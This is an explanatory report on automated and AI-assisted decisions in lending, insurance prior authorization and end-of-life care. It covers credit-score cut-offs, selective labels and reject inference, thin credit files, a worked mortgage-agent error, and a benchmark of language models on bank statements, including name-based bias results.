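# AI in Regulated Decisions: Lending, Insurance Coverage and End-of-Life Care, and the Oversight They Need

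## Regulated decisions and how far they are automated

A regulated decision is a decision about a person that the law constrains, for example by requiring reasons, forbidding discrimination or reserving the choice for a licensed professional. Banks, insurers and hospitals make such decisions every day, and many now use automated agents to help. An automated agent is software that carries out steps of a decision for an organisation or a person. It may be a fixed program that turns an application form into a score, or a large language model that reads a whole file and acts on it.

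When someone applies for a loan online and is refused within seconds, a program may well have made the decision before any employee saw the application. If a patient is unconscious in intensive care, a doctor asks the family whether treatment should continue. No program makes that decision, though one may have estimated the patient's chance of survival, and researchers are working on others that would estimate what the patient would have wanted.

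### What the law protects in each case

Nobody has a general right to a loan, so lending law mostly leaves lenders free to judge who will repay, but it regulates how they make that judgment. Applicants should have equal access to credit, and a refused applicant should be able to find out why. In the United States, the lender must send an adverse action notice that either gives the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tells the applicant of the right to obtain them. Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex, and disparate impact is unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face.

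The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific legislation. Its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. In 2023 the Berlin data protection commissioner fined a bank €300,000 over the automatic refusal of an online credit card application (*Computer sagt Nein* ["Computer says no"], 2023). The applicant had a good credit history and a high income, according to the database Enforcement Tracker. The city's summary, *Data protection supervisor imposes 550,000 euros in fines*, says the bank's offence was refusing to give the customer comprehensible reasons.

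Medicine works from professional duty and consent. A doctor needs the agreement of any patient who is able to decide. When a patient is not, *2.1.2 Decisions for Adult Patients Who Lack Capacity* (2022), part of the American Medical Association (AMA) code of ethics, asks doctors to involve the patient as far as possible. Beyond that, the doctor looks for an advance directive, a document stating what treatment a person wants if they lose the capacity to decide, and for a surrogate, who decides on the patient's behalf. The AMA's *5.2 Advance Directives* (2022) counts spoken instructions as well as written ones. The surrogate is often a relative, and *Predictors of Medical Mistrust Among Surrogate Decision-Makers of Patients in the ICU*, a study at a North Carolina hospital, defines the role as one that either the patient or state law assigns.

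A surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, not what the surrogate would want. This standard is called substituted judgment. As evidence, the AMA points to the patient's recorded preferences, views about how life should be lived, and attitudes toward sickness, suffering and particular procedures. The surrogate decides based on the patient's best interest only when nobody can know or reasonably infer any of this.

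Decisions to limit treatment are common in intensive care. *Timing matters* (Amacher, Gebert and colleagues, 2026) examined 654,660 intensive-care stays in Switzerland between 2016 and 2024. Its counts imply that doctors limited treatment in about 16% of them, by capping the treatment they would give or by withdrawing life support. The registry it used records whether each limit was based on the patient's wishes, a surrogate's input or a doctor's judgement that treatment was futile. *Treatment‐Limiting Decisions in Neurointensive Care* reports that staff in a Danish unit for patients with brain and other nervous-system injuries withdrew life-sustaining treatment from 17.9% of 694 patients and withheld it from another 7.2%.

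The human process that software might one day assist has its own weaknesses. Roughly 19% of intensive-care surrogates report moderate to severe regret long afterwards, according to *Shared Decision-Making With a Surrogate for Life-Sustaining Treatment of Critically Ill Patients*, the protocol for a research review. Amacher and colleagues found that women had 26% higher odds than men of arriving in intensive care with a treatment limit already in place, after adjustment for age, severity of illness, diagnosis and type of hospital. Part of that gap may be legitimate, since women more often had documented wishes. Amacher and colleagues also suspect rules of thumb at admission and implicit bias, but registry data cannot separate these causes.

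Palliative care relieves the symptoms and stress of serious illness at any stage, so a patient can have it alongside treatment that aims at a cure. Prior authorization is the approval a doctor or patient must get from an insurer before a treatment if the insurer is to pay for it. It mixes the two kinds of regulation, because the insurer decides about money, as a lender does, but applies a medical test of whether the patient needs the treatment. A patient who is refused can still legally have the treatment, but may not be able to afford it.

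### Predictions and decisions

A 12% chance of default is a prediction about a loan applicant, and refusing the loan is a decision. A lender can check the prediction, at least across many applicants, because about 12 in 100 of those given that figure should fail to repay. The prediction is based on how other people have behaved. SCHUFA, the large German credit agency, assumes that a person will behave much as others with comparable characteristics have.

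To decide on an applicant with a 12% predicted probability of default, a lender needs a cut-off, the predicted probability or score at which the output changes from one decision to another. A lender that refuses everyone above 10% would turn this applicant away, while one with a 15% cut-off would lend. The two lenders may agree on the applicant's risk and differ only in how much loss they will accept to gain more business. In medicine, the same prediction can lead to even more divergent decisions. A 90% chance of death within six months might lead one patient to ask for every available treatment and another to go home.

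The table gives the decisions at issue here, with the software's part in each.

| Decision | Output of the software | Who formally decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant or refuse a loan | Probability of default, or a score | The lender | Routine use |
| Approve payment for a treatment | Assessment of the request against coverage rules | The insurer | Routine use |
| Open a conversation about palliative care | Estimated risk of death | The clinician and the patient | Routine use in some hospitals |
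| Continue or stop treating a patient who cannot decide | Estimate of what the patient would choose | The surrogate, with the clinician | Proposed |

A German borrower's case shows how the third column can mislead. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96 (Verfassungsblog, 2023) and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

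In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a credit agency itself makes a decision under the GDPR when it produces a score that plays a determining role in whether a bank lends. The German court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse in almost all cases. The CJEU's reasoning was partly practical. If only the bank made a decision, the agency would not have to explain the logic behind the score to the borrower. The bank would have to explain it, but generally could not because it lacked the information. The ruling keeps the distinction between prediction and decision, but a supplier can no longer determine which category its product falls into simply by calling it a prediction.

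### Four degrees of automation

At the lowest degree of automation, software gives an estimate to the person who decides, which is how SCHUFA described its own role. At the next degree, it recommends a particular course and waits for approval. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) outlines a hospital system of this type, which would draft a patient's discharge instructions for a clinician to approve. Both degrees count as decision support, meaning that the system advises and a person decides.

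Software can also decide unless a person objects. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, describes something close to this in German banks. A credit agency's score feeds into the bank's own traffic-light model. Green approves the loan, red rejects it, and yellow sends the file to a risk analyst, who makes the final decision. Front-desk staff have no authority over clear cases, but there are exceptions. One adviser recalled that he would never have thought the bank could offer a mortgage to parents on parental leave, until a caseworker told him to process their application by hand. The safeguard worked there because an employee raised the case with a colleague who had discretion, but an applicant who deals only with a website has no employee to do this.

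At the highest degree of automation, the software decides alone. *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's €492,000 Fine* (2025), by the law firm Clyde & Co, describes a financial company whose algorithms rejected credit card applications without human oversight, although the applicants had shown good creditworthiness. As in the Berlin case, the regulator faulted the company for not adequately explaining its decisions when applicants asked for reasons.

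One institution can use several degrees of automation at once. At the traffic-light bank, a person decides on yellow applicants but usually not on red ones. A bank that nominally makes its own decisions but follows the score nearly every time is in practice at the top of the scale.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses a finer scale, based on five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work throughout, while an observer only monitors it. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from ability. Developers can make a very capable system stop and ask before every step, so better software need not mean less human involvement. The scheme fits regulated decisions imperfectly, though, because it defines the user as whoever first requests the agent's services. In lending, that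 is normally the bank or its employee, so the five roles leave out the applicant, who has the most to lose.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to ranking automation by levels, as engineers have done since Sheridan and Verplank published a list of ten in 1978. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) argues that such rankings assume a false trade-off between automation and human control. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated and gives the surgeon finer control. He accepts that some devices, such as airbags, must act without human control because there is no time for it, but notes that in medicine and finance there may be time for someone to reflect on a recommendation or consult a colleague. This seems right, and it implies that when a loan is refused in seconds, the speed is the lender's commercial choice. The four degrees are still useful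 for the narrower purpose of showing a regulator or a refused applicant whether a person made the decision.

### Scoring models and language-model agents

Most of the software in these examples is simple by current standards. A fixed scoring model applies the same unchanging formula to every applicant, using a set list of inputs such as income, existing debts and repayment history. HIIG found that German lenders mostly use rigid if-then rules, and that adaptive AI is not yet widespread in their credit checks. Some employees who work with these systems did not know whether they were using fixed rules or adaptive AI.

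A language-model agent is a large language model that plans steps, reads documents and uses software tools to finish a task. It can work from a letter or a doctor's notes, and nobody writes out its sequence of steps in advance. It also acts on other systems, whereas a scoring model only returns a number. In a hospital design by Arora and colleagues, one component reconciles the patient's medication records, another deals with insurers' authorisation portals and outpatient bookings, a third drafts the instructions, and a coordinating program sends conflicts to a clinician. The agent may read the chart and compare medication lists unsupervised, and it may propose instructions, but it may never sign a discharge order or change a standing prescription. Arora and colleagues have not yet tested the design on a real system.

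With an agent, the degree of automation can change from one step to the next, and what the software can access or change also matters. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, rank this second property from reasoning over supplied text, through read-only access and drafts that staff can amend, up to final submissions and payments that are hard to undo. Their main claim is that the two properties constrain each other. When people check the work less often, they have fewer chances to catch an error, so the agent should be able to do less that is irreversible. In one of their examples, a public body's agent sorts incoming documents and emails them to the responsible department. The designers dropped the compulsory human check once the classifier had become accurate enough, but kept a rule that sends low-confidence items to an expert. Safin and Balta give no error rates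 for either arrangement, so the example illustrates the principle but does not test it.

A lender can apply the principle fairly directly. A refusal is easy to correct while it is still a draft in a queue, but once it has reached the applicant, they may already have lost a house. Arora and colleagues recommend that a team first ask whether it needs an agent at all. They rule one out where a fixed workflow already performs adequately, where nobody can verify the outcome, or where the actions are irreversible or high-stakes. By these criteria, calculating a credit score hardly needs a language model, though reading the accompanying payslips and letters might. The criteria rule out an agent for deciding to stop treating an unconscious patient, because nobody can reverse that decision and the only person who could confirm the answer cannot speak.

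## How a credit score becomes a loan decision

When someone applies for a €10,000 loan on a bank's website, the form gives the bank their income, job and reason for borrowing. A credit agency adds the bureau file, which records past loans, current debts and missed payments, and usually sends a score that summarizes it. If the applicant already has an account at the bank, the bank can also look at the money going in and out. Software uses this information to predict the probability that the applicant will default. The lender then needs a cut-off, a price, and a rule for which cases a person should review.

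### From the file to a probability

Someone first has to convert the file into features, the measured characteristics that enter the formula. *Hidden Tails* (2026) does this for LendingClub, an American online lender that has published data on both funded and refused applications. The features include the loan amount, debt-to-income ratio, credit score, years in employment, state and purpose of the loan. When a number is missing, the program inserts the median and marks the value as missing, since its absence may be informative.

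The number of features varies widely between lenders. A German bank's scorecard used 13, according to *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026). Monedo, which made very small loans in Spain, held 2,409 on each application, according to *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024).

Logistic regression, the traditional method, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total z into a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^−z). In a toy version, every applicant starts at −3.0. A debt-to-income ratio of 30% adds 0.9, a missed payment last year adds 0.7, and six years in the same job subtracts 0.6. The total is −2.0, which gives a default probability of about 12%. Without the missed payment, it would be about 6%. Anyone with the weights can redo this calculation by hand, which is a large part of why the method appeals to lenders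 who must give reasons for their decisions.

A decision tree instead splits borrowers by a test, such as whether debts exceed 40% of income, and then applies a different test to each group. The default rate of the past borrowers in each final group becomes the prediction. Boosted trees, the usual machine-learning version, add up hundreds of small trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. They can learn that a missed payment matters more for someone already deep in debt, without an analyst specifying it. They can also represent sudden steps, such as LendingClub's hard floor on credit scores in 2014, when its lowest funded score was 662. A logistic model with a single straight-line weight for the score cannot represent such a floor unless an analyst first splits the score into bands, as Bücker did.

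A common measure of accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On Monedo's loans, Kozodoi and colleagues tried two versions of the same statistical correction. The version using a probit model, a close relative of logistic regression, reached 0.744, and the version using boosted trees to predict default reached 0.803. The difference is substantial, but Monedo's data had thousands of noisy features, and trees should do best on data like that. Bücker's German bank had only 169 defaults, and a more flexible model could easily have fitted chance patterns in so few cases.

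Who has benefited is less clear. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), a newsletter article from the European Central Bank (ECB), reports that banks credit AI with extended lending and lower default rates, but struggle to quantify the financial benefit. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) cites 2020 work by Fuster and colleagues in which more flexible models could reduce approval rates for disadvantaged groups. This can happen even when average accuracy improves, because a more accurate model also identifies more people as bad risks.

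### How many lenders use it

Adoption figures depend heavily on what the surveyor counts as AI. The European Banking Authority (EBA) reported in *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) that 92% of EU banks deploy some form of AI. That figure covers uses from meeting minutes to fraud detection, and the EBA gives no separate share for credit scoring. Its spring 2024 survey, described in *Special topic*, listed regression analysis among AI methods, so a traditional scorecard might qualify.

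In the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), ten of the 13 participating banks used AI for credit scoring. The ECB says these ten were about 67% of all the large banks reporting such a system in production, which implies a total of roughly 15. Singh and colleagues give 110 as the number of large banks in the ECB's 2024 data, so if both figures come from the same collection, about one large bank in seven was scoring borrowers with AI. The numbers rose between 2023 and 2024. Most of these systems were decision-tree models. No bank in the workshops reported using generative AI for scoring, and none let a model keep learning after deployment.

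Even this count is uncertain, because Singh and colleagues note that nobody has settled whether logistic regression is AI under the EU AI Act. The consultancy iason reports that the ECB has proposed generally keeping such models out of the act's high-risk class. All of this fits HIIG's finding that German lenders still mainly use fixed if-then rules.

The sophistication of the software does not determine how much it decides without a person. Banks told the ECB that people make the credit decisions with support from AI, except on small retail loans. Decisions on those loans are "sometimes" automated according to the ECB's summary, but "often" automated according to a later page. Some banks counted a decision as having human involvement merely because an employee would explain it if the customer asked. The ECB did not audit the banks' accounts, which came from a small sample of banks that use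 AI.

The evidence for the United States is vaguer. An August 2026 newsletter from the law firm Ballard Spahr lists credit underwriting among the decisions that AI systems now influence. Blattner and Nelson wrote in 2021 that the shift to algorithmic underwriting was under way in the mortgage market, where lenders already relied heavily on commercial credit scores. Neither source supports an estimate of the share of lenders or loans involved, and the European figures are a poor substitute because the two markets differ so much.

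### Where the cut-off comes from

Let m be the lender's margin on a repaid loan and L its loss on a default, both as shares of the amount lent and after the cost of funding and administration. A borrower with default probability p brings in m with probability 1 − p and costs L with probability p. Lending pays on average if

(1 − p)m − pL > 0, which rearranges to p < m/(m + L).

With a margin of 8% and a loss of 60%, the cut-off is 8/68, or about 11.8%. The applicant at 12% is just above it, so the bank would lose €16 on average on a €10,000 loan. It would make €52 on average on the same loan to an applicant at 11%. The cut-off applies to the riskiest borrower worth accepting, so the average default rate among accepted customers should be well below it.

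The cut-off depends heavily on the lender's margin. Kozodoi and colleagues use a slightly different profit formula, in which the lender recovers part of both the principal and the interest after a default. With an average interest rate of 17.33%, taken from US consumer-loan statistics, and a loss of half the amount due, their formula implies a cut-off at a default probability of about 29.5%. A lender charging such rates can profit from borrowers whom an ordinary bank would refuse.

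Pricing a loan and approving it are therefore partly the same decision. Rearranging the formula gives the margin at which a borrower becomes worth accepting, m = pL/(1 − p). At a 20% risk of default, the lender would need a margin of 15% rather than 8%. It cannot raise the price indefinitely, because the law may cap interest and because larger instalments make default more likely, which raises p.

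The same reasoning works for any decision with two kinds of error. Let A be the harm from wrongly accepting someone and R the harm from wrongly refusing someone. Accepting is better when pA < (1 − p)R, so the cut-off is R/(R + A). For a bank that considers only its own finances, A is L and R is m. In a hospital, the decision might be whether to start a conversation about care, based on a patient's risk of death. If a missed conversation were nine times as bad as an unnecessary one, staff should start it with anyone whose risk is above 10%. No model can remove the trade-off between the two errors while its scores for good and bad cases overlap, as they do. In *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, a logistic model using application data gave good accounts an average of 665.7 points and bad accounts 641.5.

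A refused applicant who would have repaid also loses something, perhaps a car they needed to get to work, and the bank's formula leaves this out. Suppose the loss is worth 4% of the loan. Then R rises from 8% to 12% and the cut-off from 11.8% to 16.7%, which would admit the applicant with a 12% risk of default. But default hurts borrowers too, through debt collection and a damaged credit record. If that harm is worth 30% of the loan, A rises from 60% to 90%, and the cut-off falls back to 11.8%. Whether counting the applicant's interests leads to more lending therefore depends on the size of these two harms, which lenders have no commercial reason to measure.

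A lender can also use the formula to decide which cases to send to a person. Since Chow's cost-based version of 1970, statisticians have studied classifiers that can decline to decide (*Know When to Abstain*, 2025). Suppose a review costs 1.5% of the loan and an analyst can remove a quarter of the expected loss from wrong decisions. At m = 8% and L = 60%, review is then worth its cost for applicants with a default risk between 10% and 25%. This range would be the yellow band in the German banks' traffic-light system. It extends much further above the cut-off than below it, because the expected loss from a wrong refusal shrinks only slowly as the risk rises. The band would widen if reviews cost less or analysts removed more of the loss.

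### The refused applicants' missing outcomes

All of this assumes that p is right, but a lender can check p only for the applicants it accepts. Suppose 600 of 1,000 applicants get a loan and 30 of those borrowers default, a rate of 5%. Nobody knows how many of the other 400 would have defaulted, so the rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 3%, if none would have, to 43%, if all would have.

A credit model learns from loans labelled repaid or defaulted, and those labels exist only for applicants whose loans were approved. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) expresses it in a line of notation, in which the lender computes a score and sees the outcome only if the score passes the cut-off. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem for machine learning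 in 2017. Medicine has a similar problem, called verification bias, when doctors establish the true diagnosis only for patients they chose to test.

Real lenders can face much wider gaps than the one in the example. In 2012 LendingClub issued 53,367 of the loans that *Hidden Tails* examines, and 8,644 borrowers, about 16%, defaulted. It refused another 337,277 applications, so the repayment records are consistent with a default rate anywhere between 2% and 89% for everyone who applied. The German bank accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications, but it took 63.4% of existing customers and only 6.5% of new ones. It therefore had repayment records for only about 250 of the more than 3,800 new customers who applied.

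The only direct way to find out whether applicants a model would refuse would have repaid is to lend to them. The lender Monedo approved 1,967 applications at random. Kozodoi and colleagues, three of whom worked for Monedo at the time, report that 66% of these borrowers went at least three months without paying, compared with 39% of those accepted in the normal way. Both rates are far higher than mainstream banks see. The difference suggests that Monedo's selection worked, but it also means that a lender that judges its model on accepted customers will misjudge how it performs on everyone else. In a simulation by the same group, a test on accepted customers predicted that 1.4% of future loans would go bad, when the true figure was 21%.

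If Monedo's ratio held for the 1,000 applicants, about 8.5% of them would default, including about 14% of the 400 who were refused. That 14% average is not far above the 11.8% cut-off, so the refused group would probably include many people worth lending to. But the ratio almost certainly differs between lenders, so a bank cannot simply use another lender's.

The severity of the problem depends on why the lender refused people. If the lender always follows a score calculated from recorded features, accepted and refused applicants with identical features should behave alike, and the model's problem is mainly a shortage of examples in the riskier range. The problem is worse if staff use facts that are missing from the data. For example, a bank employee may refuse someone with a good score because of a court judgment over unpaid debts. Applicants with the same recorded features then differ in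 ways the data doesn't show. Referral to a risk analyst may well help an individual with unusual circumstances, but it has the same side effect unless the bank records what the analyst knew.

### Guessing the missing outcomes

Reject inference means assigning probable outcomes to refused applicants, then training the model on both them and the real borrowers. Kozodoi and colleagues used Monedo's random loans to test several versions of reject inference, and related corrections, against real outcomes. The last column below gives the share of bad loans when the lender accepts the safest-looking 20% to 40% of applicants.

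| Treatment of refused applicants | AUC | Bad loans among accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Assume all would default | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Parcelling: assign defaults by score band, at a rate the lender chooses | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting: give more weight to borrowers who resemble the wider applicant pool | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Self-learning: label a small, carefully selected group | 0.817 | 22.1% |

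The last method, self-learning, which *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) had introduced in an earlier form, would prevent about 18 bad loans in every 1,000. In a calculation with an average loan of $375, it added $2.97 of profit per loan. Assuming that every refused applicant would have defaulted made the results much worse, and most other methods were barely better than ignoring refused applicants.

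Guessed outcomes for refused applicants were more useful for testing a model than for training it. The lender simulates these outcomes many times, using the applicants' existing scores as probabilities, and calculates the model's accuracy on borrowers and refused applicants together. Testing on accepted borrowers alone gave an AUC that was off by about 0.12, and including the simulated outcomes cut the error to 0.01. Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that a lender using this method to decide how many applicants to accept would gain $29.27 per loan, though this profit is modelled on assumed loan terms. The method also requires the lender to keep data on people it turned away, who may reasonably want it deleted.

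Bücker has a more fundamental objection. The standard statistical method of correcting for facts that staff knew but the data lack needs a characteristic that predicts repayment but did not influence the lender's decision. A lender trying to predict default will already have used any characteristic that predicts it, so no characteristic meets both conditions.

Bücker co-wrote a 2013 study of the German bank that relied on such a characteristic, the number of months at the current address. He has now reproduced that study almost to the last decimal and found that the variable had practically no power to predict default. This left it almost entirely open how strongly the bank's decisions tracked true creditworthiness. For otherwise similar applicants, the odds of acceptance for someone who would repay might have been 1.6 times those for someone who would default, or 600,000 times. None of the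 bank's other 12 characteristics would have worked, and LendingClub's much larger 2014 data set, with 1.8 million applications, had no suitable one either.

The two results can be reconciled because Monedo had two advantages. Its approvals were fully automated, so its data probably included most of the factors behind its decisions, and it could use the random loans to check whether a correction had worked. A bank with many manual decisions and no random loans has neither advantage. Bücker also cites recent work by Scarone and Baeza-Yates in which repeated retraining with reject inference raised overall accuracy while the model caught far fewer of the cases it was meant to find, so a bank that tracked only accuracy would have thought the model was improving.

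### Lending at random

Random approvals avoid the guesswork, but the lender loses money on them. Suppose the 400 refused applicants would default at a rate of 20%. At the margin and loss given earlier, each €10,000 loan to one of them would cost the lender €560 on average. Forty such loans would cost €22,400 and produce about eight defaults. With so few defaults, the estimated default rate could easily be wrong by 12 percentage points in either direction. Four hundred loans would narrow this to about four points but cost €224,000. The borrowers who default would also have been better off with a refusal.

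A cheaper design randomises approval only for applicants whose predicted default risk is just above the cut-off. At a predicted risk of 13%, the average loss is €84 a loan. The lender learns about the applicants who would be affected by a small change in the cut-off, but not about those far above it. The law also limits such experiments. In the United States, card issuers and mortgage lenders must assess whether a customer can repay, as Ballard Spahr explains, so they could not replace that assessment with a lottery.

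Blattner and Nelson used existing records in two ways to estimate whether rejected mortgage applicants would have repaid. First, they checked whether these applicants defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. Among people who had both a mortgage and other debts, defaults on the two were highly correlated. Second, they used the fact that US banks lend more freely just before an examination under the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law that encourages banks to serve their whole local area. Some people who get a mortgage then would have been refused a few months later, and their repayment shows how risky borderline applicants are. Neither method requires anyone to make a deliberately bad loan, but a single lender would have trouble using either without credit-agency records from across the market.

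### Thin files

Some applicants have so little in their credit bureau files that their repayment is hard to predict even with a perfect method. Lenders call these thin files. A young person, a recent immigrant or someone who has always paid in cash may have one short loan on record, or none.

Blattner and Nelson linked credit reports for 50 million Americans to property records and demographic data. They found that VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default less accurately for minority and low-income mortgage applicants, with an AUC 7% to 9% lower. Training a separate model for each group hardly narrowed the gap, whether the model was logistic regression or more advanced machine learning, and giving the disadvantaged group more weight in training didn't help much either. Differences in the credit files, such as few loans, short histories and little variety of credit,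 explained roughly half of the gap. Most of the rest appeared among people with no recorded default. Blattner and Nelson suspect that this part reflects differences in how defaults are reported and in how predictable default is.

A noisy credit score can do harm even if it is accurate on average. A sensible lender gives a noisier score less weight and moves its estimate of the applicant's risk closer to the average for similar applicants. Suppose that average is 15% and an applicant's file suggests 5%. If the lender gives the file half the weight, the estimate is 10% and the applicant passes the 11.8% cut-off. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the noise in minority applicants' scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as for other applicants. On the same assumptions, the lender would give a minority applicant's file a weight of only about 17%. The estimate would then be 13.3%, and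 the applicant would be refused despite having the same evidence of good behaviour. The effect reverses in a pool of mostly safe applicants, where a noisy score helps risky applicants by moving their estimates toward a low average.

In a simulation of the mortgage market, giving every group equally precise credit scores would remove up to about half of the gap in approval rates. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom it had been inefficient to refuse, so lenders would gain too. The simulation used pre-2021 data and held everything else in the market constant. Whether such a gap is unlawful discrimination is a separate legal question.

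Applicants with little credit history also tend to stay in that position. Someone refused a loan can't build the repayment record that would make the next application easier, and the lender gets no outcome from which to correct its model. New kinds of data might help, and *AI-BAAM* tries bank statements for this purpose. It reports that its model placed none of the rejected applicants in the low-risk category, and treats this as support for extending the scorecard to businesses with little credit history. That seems too optimistic. The model was trained on approved applicants, and its ratings were consistent with the lender's earlier refusals, but none of the rejected businesses had been given a loan, so there were no repayments to check those ratings against.

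## Language-model agents in loan processing

Before a scoring model can rate a mortgage applicant, someone has to fill in its inputs by going through pay slips, tax forms and bank statements, comparing them with the application and asking for whatever is missing. Lenders have started to give parts of this work to language-model agents. An agent can read the documents, reconcile the figures, request a missing page and draft the credit memo, the summary an underwriter uses to decide. If the lender allows it, the agent can also take the next step, such as ordering an appraisal or sending the applicant a letter.

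*AI in mortgages* (Alba, 2026) describes agents that extract income, employment and credit details and enter them in the standard US application form. It cites a survey by the consulting firm Stratmor in which 38% of mortgage lenders reported using AI or machine learning in 2024, up from 15% in 2023. Those figures cover every kind of AI, so the share using agents was probably much smaller.

### One mortgage file, step by step

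Suppose an applicant earns $6,500 a month before tax and pays $350 a month on a car loan. The mortgage she wants would cost $2,100 a month, so her debt payments would take 37.7% of her income. The lender's limit is 43%. Last month she also made a one-time payment of $400 toward her sister's rent.

The agent first copies her income and employer from the pay slips and tax forms. It then searches her bank statement for regular payments and mistakenly counts the $400 as a monthly housing cost.

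Reconciliation should expose this, because the applicant listed no such cost on her form. But if the agent has already added the $400 to the form, the two documents will match because both contain the same mistake. The agent asks her for a missing page of her tax return, but it finds no conflict that would prompt it to ask about the rent.

Her debts now come to $2,850 a month, or 43.8% of her income, and the arithmetic is correct. The credit memo lists $750 a month in existing obligations and a ratio above the limit. An underwriter who reads only the memo has no reason to doubt it, and the agent moves the file to the refusal queue. Any notice she gets will give excessive debt as the reason.

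The error became harder to spot at each step because each document contained less detail than the one before. The bank statement showed a date and a payee, the form showed an amount, and the memo showed only a total. The opposite mistake, missing a real debt, would pass through these documents in the same way and could leave her with a loan she can't afford.

### Testing models on bank statements

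*MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents what the team believes is the first public test of language models on questions about bank statements. The team works at Columbia University and Tidalwave, a mortgage technology company that helped fund the research.

The researchers started with questions that real users had put to a loan-assistant chatbot and kept 47 that were common, useful and answerable, such as which deposits count as large and whether the payroll deposits match the employers on the application. Because real bank records are private, they took summary statistics from 300 applicants' statements and generated artificial statements with similar patterns. Each covers 60 days, with about 34 transactions on average. A program then edited the documents to give each question a known answer, for instance by adding or removing "buy now, pay later" payments until there were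 exactly three. Four versions of each question made 188 cases. Just over half of the questions also require the application form, which has 162 fields.

Most questions require a list of transactions as the answer, and the team scored these with F1, which gives partial credit. F1 combines the share of listed transactions that are correct with the share of all correct transactions that the model listed. The team also built an agent, CRIT, which has a model rate its confidence in each transaction from 1 to 5 and keeps only those rated 5. All figures in the table are percentages averaged over three runs.

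| Model | Overall F1 | Exactly right | Yes/no questions | Transaction lists (F1) | List questions with a wrong extra item | Overall F1 with CRIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.8 | 77.1 | 97.0 | 72.2 | 36.7 | 83.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.7 | 78.0 | 89.3 | 79.7 | 25.7 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.9 | 76.8 | 94.6 | 72.3 | 34.7 | 80.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 64.0 | 60.5 | 66.1 | 63.4 | 42.3 | 72.6 |
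| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.1 | 51.4 | 36.3 | 63.0 | 48.7 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 51.2 | 46.5 | 42.3 | 54.8 | 54.0 | 59.8 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 38.5 | 32.3 | 35.7 | 41.9 | 72.3 | 42.4 |

Even Gemini's 97% on yes/no questions would leave many files with at least one mistake. If a file needed 20 such answers and the errors were independent, the agent would get all 20 right only 54% of the time. Many of those mistakes wouldn't change the decision, and later steps might correct others. Toles and colleagues tested single questions, so they didn't measure how often an error remains at the end of a file.

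The lowest yes/no scores look suspicious. The answer is yes in half of these cases, so random guessing would score about 50%, yet three models scored lower. The models were told not to think aloud, and a second prompt then reduced each answer to yes or no. This process may have failed for those three models, so I would not conclude from these scores alone that they read bank statements so poorly.

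All seven models were far more likely to add a wrong transaction than to miss a correct one. Gemini added at least one wrong transaction in 36.7% of list questions and missed no correct ones. An extra item makes the applicant look worse in a list of debts and better in a list of income.

The team reviewed Gemini's 36 wrong answers on transaction lists. In twelve, Gemini put a transaction in the wrong category, such as treating a personal loan as a "buy now, pay later" purchase. In ten, it matched amounts incorrectly, for example by accepting rent payments that exceeded the total on the application. Eight came from gaps in industry knowledge, such as treating all wire transfers as international. In four, Gemini misread the question's conditions, including the example above, where it classed a single housing payment as recurring. The other two fitted none of these groups. Access to the underwriting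 guide of Fannie Mae, a company that buys US mortgages, didn't help and sometimes made results worse. The guide mostly covers procedure and doesn't settle cases like a monthly Venmo payment to a roommate.

Errors also tended to repeat. The team made two sets of documents for each question and answer. When Gemini failed on the first set, it failed on the second 76% of the time, compared with 7% when it answered the first correctly. Toles and colleagues conclude that most errors come from false beliefs rather than chance. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a model that guesses at a hard list will also usually fail both times. But the failures cluster on particular questions, so a lender could find those questions and give them to a person. Running the same model again would probably be a poor check.

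CRIT improved six of the seven models and made DeepSeek worse. The confidence ratings may not explain the whole gain, because CRIT's prompt also instructed models to think aloud.

### Names and foreign deposits

In a further experiment, the team inserted a transfer into the bank statement, changed only the sender's name, and asked which deposits "could be of foreign origin". On average, the seven models flagged 15.7% of transfers from people with English names and 74.0% of those from people with Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names, a gap of 58.3 percentage points. CRIT reduced the average gap to 33.1 points, but its effect varied widely between models. GPT-5.5's gap fell from 42 points to zero, while Claude's stayed at 58.

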